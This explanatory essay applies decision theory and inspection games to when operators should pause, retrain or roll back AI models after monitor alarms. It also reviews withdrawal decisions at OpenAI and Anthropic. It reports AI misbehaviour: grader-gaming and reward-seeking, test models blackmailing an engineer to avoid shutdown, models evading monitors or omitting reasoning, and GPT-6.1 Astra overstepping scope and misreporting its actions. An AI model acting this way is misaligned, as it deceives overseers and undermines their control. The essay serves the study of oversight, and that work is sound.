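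Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep completeness but weaken the other condition. They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People typically prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for black implies that black has a probability below 50% in the second urn, and preferring it for red implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

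Under the usual independence condition, a preference between two actions should not change if each is mixed with the same third action in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has a guaranteed result. They add uncertainty aversion: if two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because it can hedge against not knowing the probabilities. They prove that a person whose preferences meet these two conditions and a few standard ones acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of priors. This is the worst-case rule, so it can lead to the reversal after an alarm.

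Elga's argument for sharp probabilities uses two bets on an uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers the bets one immediately after the other, and the person choosing knows this in advance, receives no new evidence in between and cares only about money. The argument has three steps:

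1. A perfectly rational person would accept at least one bet, because accepting both guarantees a gain of $5 and rejecting both gains nothing.
2. A person with a sharp probability always does so. Bet A is favourable if the claim's probability is below 60%, and bet B is favourable if it is above 40%.
3. No plausible rule for people with imprecise probabilities ensures this.

If the probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the lowest expected gain is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. A person who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately therefore rejects both.

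Most of Elga's paper defends the third step. Permissive rules let a person reject any bet that looks bad under some probability in the range, so the person may reject both. A strict rule, such as using the midpoint of the range, gives exact betting odds. Elga argues that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify exact odds. In a later list of corrections, he accepts an objection to his description of the midpoint rule. The rule can lead to bets that no one with sharp probabilities would make, which he thinks makes it even worse.

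Elga also considers rules that connect the two choices. One tells people to narrow their range of probabilities to fit their first choice, but rejecting a bet on rain is not evidence about the weather. Another tells them to plan to accept the second bet if they reject the first. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to follow the plan, because the second bet has the same possible results whether or not anyone offered the first. He makes a similar objection to judging the two choices together as a sequence.

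Philosophers have replied to each of the disputed steps. Levi rejects the first step and accepts that a rational person may turn down both bets. Bradley and Steele, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also defend rules that allow a person to do so. They add that an argument like Elga's would prove that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong.

Others reject the third step. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case. According to the encyclopedia, both Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid rejecting both bets, and Elga acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele object that this kind of rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

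The reply based on planning is stronger for a company than for the person in Elga's example. A company can write its response to alarms into a procedure, and staff who break the procedure may have to justify themselves to managers or regulators. This gives them a reason to follow the plan after an alarm that they would not have without it. It solves the practical problem of changing policy after every alarm, but it does not show that the original policy was good.

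Sets of probabilities can also keep the operator from learning, a problem the encyclopedia calls belief inertia. Someone who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for a claim still has that whole range after seeing ordinary evidence. Something similar happens if the operator treats each false-alarm rate from 1% to 25% as a separate fixed possibility and applies Bayes' rule within each one. After 50 fault-free weeks without an alarm, 25% is still in the set, although the chance of that record at a 25% rate is less than one in a million. The operator can avoid this by removing rates that fit the evidence very badly, or by using a set of priors that each spread their probability over many rates. Both solutions require further judgements about which rates or priors to include.

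Benavoli and colleagues defend incomplete preferences for a reason specific to AI. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and people usually have to choose even when they cannot rank the answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such people will seem irrational to a system learning from their choices, because they may choose differently on different occasions. Similarly, if a company's staff sometimes paused a model and sometimes rolled it back after an alarm because they could not rank the two responses, someone reading the record might mistake this for carelessness or a change in priorities.

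### What unknown error rates change

An operator who does not know the false-alarm rate can still use much of the expected-utility calculation. Even without a prior over the rate, the operator can rule out retraining and put an upper limit on how much worse rolling back can be than the best response. For a single decision, the operator only needs to judge whether the rate is below 2.4%, between 2.4% and 16.6%, or above 16.6%.

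The operator can no longer say that the evidence alone determines the action. If one person expects a false-alarm rate of 20% and another expects 10%, both can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to respond to alarms. Elga's argument, even if it succeeds, would show only that each of them should have a sharp probability, and he says explicitly that two people may have different ones based on the same evidence. The operator should therefore publish the prior along with the losses.

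For this decision, a prior with a mean between the two boundaries is easier to defend than the worst-case rule, because it leads to the same policy before and after the alarm and lets the operator learn from each week's result. Minimax regret is a useful check, since it favours the same action without a prior. The worst-case rule is more attractive if a large loss would be disastrous, but the loss table should already reflect how bad each outcome is, so using the rule out of fear of a disaster may count its severity twice.

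Better measurement would settle more of the disagreement than a better rule would. Suppose a year of checks showed that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 12.3%, as in the earlier example with two false alarms in 49 fault-free weeks. Continuing after an alarm would no longer be best at any rate in the range. The largest regret from rolling back would fall from 0.63 to 0.16, and the worst-case rule applied in advance would also favour rollback. The same rule applied after an alarm would still favour pausing, because the checks would not have ruled out a rate as low as 1%.

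## When the model responds to the monitor

The calculations so far treat the detector's error rates as fixed, even when the operator does not know them. That is reasonable for a broken data feed, which behaves the same whether or not anyone watches it. An AI model may behave differently if it has learned about a monitor, and training can also shape its behaviour to suit that monitor. The alarm rate then depends on the model as well as the detector.

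### What silence proves

Suppose for now that a faulty update is the only possible fault. The weekly detector catches 80% of faulty updates, so after a week without an alarm, the probability of a faulty update falls from 2% to 0.4%, as before.

Suppose a faulty model looks normal to the detector. It sets off an alarm in 5% of weeks, just as a sound model does, so a week without an alarm is equally likely whether or not the model is faulty. The probability of a fault therefore stays at 2%, however many weeks pass without an alarm.

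The basic influence diagram cannot show this difference, because the only arrow into the reading comes from the fault state. The operator can add a chance node for the model's behaviour between the fault state and the reading, with a second arrow into it from whatever the model has learned about the monitor. The 80% figure is then an average over the ways a faulty model might behave, and it holds only while the probabilities of those behaviours stay the same.

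An operator will rarely know whether a faulty update would look normal, but can estimate the probability that it would. The next table applies this to the full weekly example, which also includes changed inputs.

| Chance that a faulty update looks normal | Probability of an update fault after an alarm | Probability of an update fault after silence | Best response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.4% | roll back |
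| 50% | 11% | 1.2% | roll back |
| 75% | 6% | 1.6% | retrain |
| 100% | 1.4% | 2.0% | continue |

Rollback is the best response to an alarm when that chance is below about 55%. Above that, most true alarms come from changed inputs, so retraining is better. Above about 77%, the operator should ignore the alarms. A worst-case rule, like those in the previous section, would ignore them even when the chance is low.

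When the detector raises no alarm, continuing is best in every row, because even a 2% probability of an update fault is well below the 8% that would justify a rollback. The danger is overrating the detector. If faulty updates always look normal and the operator rolls back after every alarm, the expected weekly loss is 3.68 units, compared with the 2.33 the operator believes it to be and 3.20 with no detector.

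### A diagram with two decision-makers

If the model's behaviour depends on what the operator is likely to do, the diagram can treat the model as a second decision-maker. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced diagrams of this kind in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. These diagrams have the usual nodes and arrows, but each decision node and value node belongs to a particular agent.

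In their main example, Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view, so she considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can hire a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

A decision rule gives the probability that an agent will choose each option, for each set of information it might have at the time. The probability table of a chance node has the same form, so fixing an agent's rule turns its decision into a chance node. An operator who knew how the model would behave in every situation could return to the ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker.

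Koller and Milch also work out when one agent needs to know another's decision rule. Bob does not need to know how likely Alice is to poison his tree, because he can see whether it is sick, and its survival depends on that and on whether he calls a doctor. Alice, however, needs to know how readily Bob would call one. In a second example, one card player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and another sees only the bet. The second player cannot infer anything about the card from the bet without knowing how the first player bets with good and bad cards.

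An operator reading a detector is in the position of the second card player. The reading reflects the model's behaviour, but what the operator can infer from it depends on how a faulty model would behave.

The usual solution for such a diagram is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Koller and Milch find equilibria by splitting a large game into smaller ones wherever one decision does not depend on the rule for another. This took an hour and 21 minutes for an example in which 34 landowners each decide what to build along a new road, a game whose tree would have about 3 × 10³² end points. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software for the same task.

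### An inspection game

Game theorists have studied monitoring since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in auditing and environmental surveillance as well as arms control. It starts from an ordinary statistical test, like the ones behind most detectors. The test becomes a game when the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

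In an example game with invented numbers, the operator decides each week whether to run a thorough inspection, which always reveals misbehaviour in time to prevent harm. The operator loses 5 units for each inspection and 100 if misbehaviour goes unnoticed. The model gains 1 unit if its misbehaviour goes unnoticed and loses 9 if the operator discovers it.

| | Model behaves | Model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
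| Operator inspects | operator loses 5, model gets 0 | operator loses 5, model loses 9 |
| Operator does not inspect | operator loses 0, model gets 0 | operator loses 100, model gains 1 |

No fixed pair of choices by the operator and the model is stable. If the operator always inspects, the model behaves, which makes the inspections a waste of money. If the operator then stops inspecting, the model misbehaves, and inspections become worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium of such a game, both sides choose at random.

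Let *p* be the probability of an inspection and *q* the probability of misbehaviour. The model's average gain from misbehaving is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. The operator loses 5 units by inspecting and an average of 100*q* by not inspecting, and these losses are equal when *q* is 5%. In equilibrium, the operator therefore inspects in 10% of weeks, the model misbehaves in 5%, and the operator loses an average of 5 units a week.

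Each side's behaviour in equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs. If the model lost 19 units when discovered instead of 9, the operator would inspect only half as often, but the model would still misbehave in 5% of weeks and the operator's expected loss would still be 5 units. Reducing the cost of each inspection to 1 unit would work better, because the model would then misbehave in only 1% of weeks and the operator's expected loss would fall to 1 unit.

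The operator can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance and telling the model. If the operator inspects in 11% of weeks, the model loses 0.1 units on average by misbehaving, so it behaves. The operator then loses only 0.11 × 5 = 0.55 units a week. In theory, a rate of exactly 10% is enough, for a loss of 0.5, but a slightly higher rate gives the model a definite reason to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits Maschler with the observation that an inspector who commits can use essentially the same inspection rate as without commitment, but the other side then always complies.

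Committing to an inspection rate works only if the operator keeps inspecting a model that always behaves well, despite the temptation to stop. A company could write the rate into its procedures and use a random-number generator to choose which weeks to inspect, so that staff could not skip inspections unnoticed.

Real inspections also make mistakes. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who announce their procedure but may raise false alarms, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party still complies. Suppose that in the game above an inspection discovers misbehaviour with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a well-behaved model with probability *f*, at the same loss of 9 to the model. Misbehaviour then does not pay if the inspection rate is above

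1 ÷ (10*d* − 9*f*).

For *d* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the operator must inspect in at least 13.2% of weeks. False alarms raise the required rate because they make good behaviour less rewarding. If inspections catch less than 14.5% of misbehaviour, even inspecting every week would not deter the model.

### Whether an AI model has such payoffs

The inspection game assumes that the model prefers some results to others, knows how likely an inspection is, and acts accordingly. Many faults do not fit this description. A model that gives bad advice because of corrupted training data will give the same advice at any inspection rate, so the ordinary diagram is the right one for it.

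Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing code that passes only the specific tests. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a motive to perform well in training and evaluation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a motive directly. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, where the grader may be a scoring system in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in deployment. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone. Apollo Research's abstract of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that a model seeking a good grade and a model trying to do the task properly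 behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one programming style and another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used the style its graders rewarded in 80% of its answers and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

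They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's attempts. The run included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it. The late version's decision to keep or break its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief made little difference to the early version.

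To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second such model, which seemed to have learned the habit less thoroughly, changed much less.

These results make it reasonable to consider that a model might respond to its monitor, but they do not supply the values 1 and 9 used in the inspection game. The researchers tested unfinished versions of o3 whose beliefs they had altered with extra training, and most of the tests concerned harmless choices of programming style. It is also unclear what would be a loss for a deployed model. Discovery might lead to retraining or withdrawal, but the model may have no stable preference about either.

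Developers might be able to change the payoffs. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI system something it wants, unless its developers notice it acting dangerously. In the inspection game, a 10-unit reward that the model would lose if caught would cut the inspection rate needed for deterrence from 10% to 5%. This works only if the model's wants take few resources to satisfy and it believes the promise of a reward.

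An operator who announces inspections to deter misbehaviour could also leave the monitor with less reasoning to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### Equilibrium or a subjective probability

An operator who does not know the model's payoffs cannot calculate an equilibrium. The operator can instead treat the model's behaviour as an uncertain quantity, like the weather, assign probabilities to it, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

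Decision theorists have argued about this since at least 1982, when Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* examined the effects of applying subjective probability to games. On their view, many traditional distinctions in game theory, such as the one between two-player games and larger ones, matter much less, but the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more.

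Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that rejecting game theory's solutions throws away useful information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He argued that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations about one another even when they do not expect complete rationality.

The inspection game illustrates Harsanyi's worry. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 2% chance of misbehaviour each week, whatever the inspection rate. Not inspecting then has an expected loss of 2, which is less than the loss of 5 from inspecting, so the operator never inspects. But a rational model that knew this would misbehave every week, causing a loss of 100 each time. The operator's mistake is to assume that the probability of misbehaviour does not depend on the inspection policy. Someone who takes the subjective view can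 avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of misbehaviour at each inspection rate.

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for working out such probabilities. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe how a defender can use it against an attacker:

1. Assign probabilities to what the attacker might want, believe and be able to do.
2. Draw one possible attacker from these probabilities and work out what that attacker would do in response to each defence.
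3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which the attacker chooses an action is the probability of that action.
4. Choose the defence with the lowest expected loss, given these probabilities.

The method also allows for uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. A defender might think it equally likely that the opponent seeks an equilibrium, acts without considering the defender, or assumes that the defender acts without considering the opponent.

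In the inspection game, the operator might assign a 90% probability to the model never misbehaving, 1% to it misbehaving every week regardless of inspections, and 9% to it responding to inspections. For a model that responds, the operator considers losses of 4, 9 and 19 units on discovery equally likely. Models with these losses would stop misbehaving at inspection rates of 20%, 10% and 5% respectively.

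| Inspection rate | Chance of misbehaviour in a week | Expected weekly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.0 |
| just over 5% | 7% | 6.9 |
| just over 10% | 4% | 4.1 |
| just over 20% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1% | 5.0 |

The best choice is to inspect in slightly more than 20% of weeks, which is enough to deter even the model whose payoff falls least when it is discovered. An operator who assumed that discovery always lowers the model's payoff by 9 units would commit to inspecting in just over 10% of weeks and expect to lose about 0.5, but under the beliefs in the table the expected loss at that rate is 4.1. If the chance of a fault that inspections do not deter were above 5% instead of 1%, inspecting every week would be best.

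The approaches differ mainly in what a developer has to know or assume:

| Approach | What the developer needs besides its own losses |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | the model's payoffs and beliefs about outcomes, with both sides knowing all of this about each other |
| Equilibrium with incomplete information | a probability for each possible type of model, which both sides share |
| Adversarial risk analysis | the developer's own probabilities for the model's wants, beliefs and way of choosing |
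| Probability from past behaviour | a record that still represents how the model behaves |

Banks and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that both sides in a security problem share this knowledge, because adversaries conceal what they want. The assumption seems just as unrealistic for a developer and a model. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that the equilibrium approach needs more inputs. With *n* players who move simultaneously, Bayesian game theory requires *n* × (*n* − 1) probability distributions, while adversarial risk analysis requires only *n* − 1. An operator and four interacting models make five players, so the two methods require 20 and 4 distributions.

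But each of those distributions can be hard to obtain. To predict what an attacker will do, a defender may have to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the defender has no more information and using an uninformative distribution for the rest. They cite evidence that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, but this may not be true of an AI model.

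Estimating probabilities from past behaviour is easier but risky. If the operator starts with a belief equivalent to one case of misbehaviour in 20 weeks, then inspects 80 weeks and finds none, the estimate falls to one in 100 weeks. But if the model can tell when an inspection is likely, this record shows only how it behaves during inspections.

Banks and colleagues show that adversarial risk analysis and the equilibrium with incomplete information recommend the same defence when the opponent sees the defender's choice before acting and both methods use the same probabilities. Announcing an inspection rate lets the model see the operator's choice first, so the quality of the probabilities matters more than which method the operator uses. Adversarial risk analysis is more practical here because it can include a model with no motives. The equilibrium calculation is still useful for finding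 out how badly a policy would do against a model that exploited it.

### Retraining that hides a fault

Retraining can make the detector less informative even if the model has no motives. Suppose staff collect the outputs that set off alarms and train the model to stop producing them. The training favours any change that stops the alarms, whether it removes the fault or only makes the fault look normal.

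Suppose an investigation puts the probability of an update fault at 50%, and the operator retrains the model. Retraining removes the fault 70% of the time and otherwise only hides it from the detector. The probability that a fault remains is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. If the next reading is silent, an operator who still uses the old error rates will calculate

(0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.95) = 3.6%.

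The correct probability is still 15%, because a hidden fault produces silence as often as a sound model does. If the losses in the weekly example still apply, rolling back is better, with an expected loss of 8.3 compared with 15 for continuing. The mistaken figure of 3.6% would make continuing appear better, with an expected loss of 3.6 compared with 8.1 for rolling back.

The operator can represent this in the influence diagram by splitting the update fault into a visible fault and a hidden one, and letting retraining turn the visible fault into the hidden one. The operator need not assume that retraining hides every fault it fails to remove. In this example, the operator should leave the retrained model in service after a silent reading only if retraining hides less than about 37% of the faults that survive it.

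Rollback does not have this problem, because it restores an earlier version without training it to satisfy the detector. Suppose rollback also removes the fault 70% of the time, and both versions share the fault in the remaining cases. The probability of a remaining fault is again 15%, but the detector still catches 80% of such faults, so silence reduces the probability to 3.6%. The two repairs are equally likely to work, but the operator can use the detector to check only the rollback. This advantage disappears if the earlier version's faults already looked normal to the detector.

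In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a case in which training improved a test result more than it improved the model. Their test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the model did not take the unethical option reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

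But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar cases. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

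The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the largest set of test-like cases had, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader audit. So retraining does not have to spoil a detector, and the risk is greatest when the training material closely resembles what the detector looks for.

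Claude may simply have learned to behave well in one kind of situation, and nothing in the study implies that it was hiding its behaviour on purpose. Either way, a good score on the test no longer gives an operator strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could respond to the monitor more deliberately. While a grader is watching, a model that seeks rewards can look the same as one that shares its developers' aims. Training the reward-seeking model not to misbehave may therefore change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

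In both cases, it helps to keep a second detector out of training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their separate audits. Suppose such an audit catches 60% of the faults that retraining has hidden and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it raises no alarm after retraining, the probability of a fault falls from 15% to 6.9%, just low enough to leave the model in service. If it raises an alarm, the probability increases to 68%.

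If the operator responds to that alarm by discarding the model and training a new one from scratch, the audit stays as informative as before. A silent result for the new model would again mean a 6.9% chance of a fault, if the new model was as likely as the old one to have a fault before the audit. If the operator instead trains the existing model on the cases that the audit flagged, the audit could become as uninformative as the first detector.

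### Monitors and more capable models

A detector can also become less sensitive because the models have changed. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it.

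OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined some of those decisions. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that the chain of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

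The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In AISI's simulated tests, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones.

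According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning. It found that models can leave things out of their written reasoning, but in tests where researchers told them to do so. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often a deployed model will do it.

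In the weekly example, suppose the operator measured the 80% true-alarm rate for update faults on an earlier version of the model, but the detector catches only 40% of them in the current version. The value of rolling back after alarms then falls from 0.87 units a week to 0.15. If the detector catches fewer than about 39% of update faults, retraining is a better response to an alarm than rollback, and below about 23% the operator should ignore the alarms. The operator would not notice the drop from 80% to 40% quickly by counting alarms, because it lowers the overall alarm rate only from 8.7% to 7.9%.

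The operator could measure the rate again by planting known faults, but the same news report says that models often consider whether someone is evaluating them. It is safer to also inspect ordinary work from weeks chosen at random after the work is finished, so that the model cannot behave differently in the weeks staff will examine.

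## How AI companies have decided to withdraw or hold back models

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described several decisions to withdraw or hold back models. Their accounts describe what staff knew and did, but include no influence diagrams, fault probabilities or numerical losses. No AI company is known to have published an influence diagram or a loss table for the choice between leaving a model in service, pausing it and rolling it back. The accounts appeared after users had complained or a newspaper had reported the story, so the decisions they describe may not be typical of those that companies make quietly.

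### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence staff had before releasing the update. The automatic evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those from the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts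 but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In the diagram, this decision is a choice between releasing and withholding the update, with sycophancy as one possible fault state. The evaluations and the A/B test produced numbers, while the testers gave only an impression. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of the harm a sycophantic model could do or of the loss from delaying the update.

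An explicit influence diagram might have changed this decision, because someone would have had to estimate how often a sycophantic model does well in an A/B test. People often like agreeable answers, as OpenAI notes, so a good result is weak evidence against sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 5% of updates have such a fault, and that testers have doubts about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If testers have doubts about an update, the probability that it is faulty rises from 5% to 14%. If sycophantic updates are as likely as sound ones to do well in the A/B test, a good result leaves that probability at 14%. Someone who thinks faulty updates are only a quarter as likely to do well would lower the probability to 4%.

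If the losses are the same as in the weekly example, withholding a sound update loses 8 units, and releasing a faulty one loses 92 units more than withholding it. Withholding is then better when the probability that the update is faulty is above 8%, so the two readings of the same A/B test lead to opposite decisions.

The diagram could have shown that a direct test for sycophancy was worth more than further evidence that users liked the model. It could not have supplied the 60% and the 20%, for which OpenAI would have needed a record of testers' past doubts and of how the updates turned out.

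Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Rollback was the natural choice by then, because the update had introduced the fault and OpenAI had an earlier version ready. The basic diagram leaves out the option of a prompt change, a quick, partial repair to use while a slower one is under way. At 10 units of harm a day, as in the weekly example, a prompt change that halved the harm would prevent 5 units during a one-day rollback.

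### Faults around Claude

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were harder to find. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), gives dates for two of them. One reduced the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

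The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three technical failures. The system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and too often selected lower-quality responses. All three were faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, so retraining Claude would not have fixed them.

User complaints were the main signal of the three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues. The complaints first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In its log, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping staff isolate the faults. Staff then fixed each one, a month after the first had begun. Anthropic does not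 mention in the log any plan to pause the affected models, or state any loss from the poor answers or from a possible pause.

An influence diagram would not have sped this up much, because no detector gave a clear reading of the faults. Averages can hide such faults. If a fault doubles the share of bad answers from 5% to 10%, but only for 2% of requests, the overall share rises to 5.1%. Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so separate readings for each model and platform would have been more informative than one overall score.

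The diagram would also have needed a different structure. The weekly example's single fault node allows only one fault at a time, so evidence for one fault counts against the others. Staff using it might have stopped looking after they found the first of Anthropic's three faults. With a separate chance node for each fault, the diagram would cover all eight combinations.

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, when its programming tool, Claude Code, drew complaints about quality. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

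| Change | Purpose | Effect | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | shorter waits | users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
| 26 March: deleting old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | faster resumption | a bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
| 16 April: limits on the length of answers | fewer words | worse coding | 4 days |

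The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Complaints were again hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and at first the problems did not appear in staff's own use or in the evaluations.

The change of 4 March had roughly the effects Anthropic expected. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and staff thought the trade-off was worthwhile, but users disagreed. In an influence diagram, this mistake would be in the value node, so a diagram that used Anthropic's own estimate of the losses would have led to the same change.

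The limits on answer length better illustrate the value of measurement. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and they reversed the change at once. Running that evaluation earlier could have prevented the release, and Anthropic now plans to run a broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

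Anthropic also asked two of its models to review the code that had caused the forgetfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Code review by a model may become a useful detector, but one known bug is very little evidence of its true-alarm rate.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

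*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the model was not always honest about its actions, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools even when this might be unsafe.

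Some signals favoured release. The model was less prone to "laziness", and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that it was expected to be much better at tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI decided that the gains did not make up for the regressions. It could have retrained the model and released it later, or released it with tighter restrictions, but it moved on to a successor. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later, on 17 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI still sold the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

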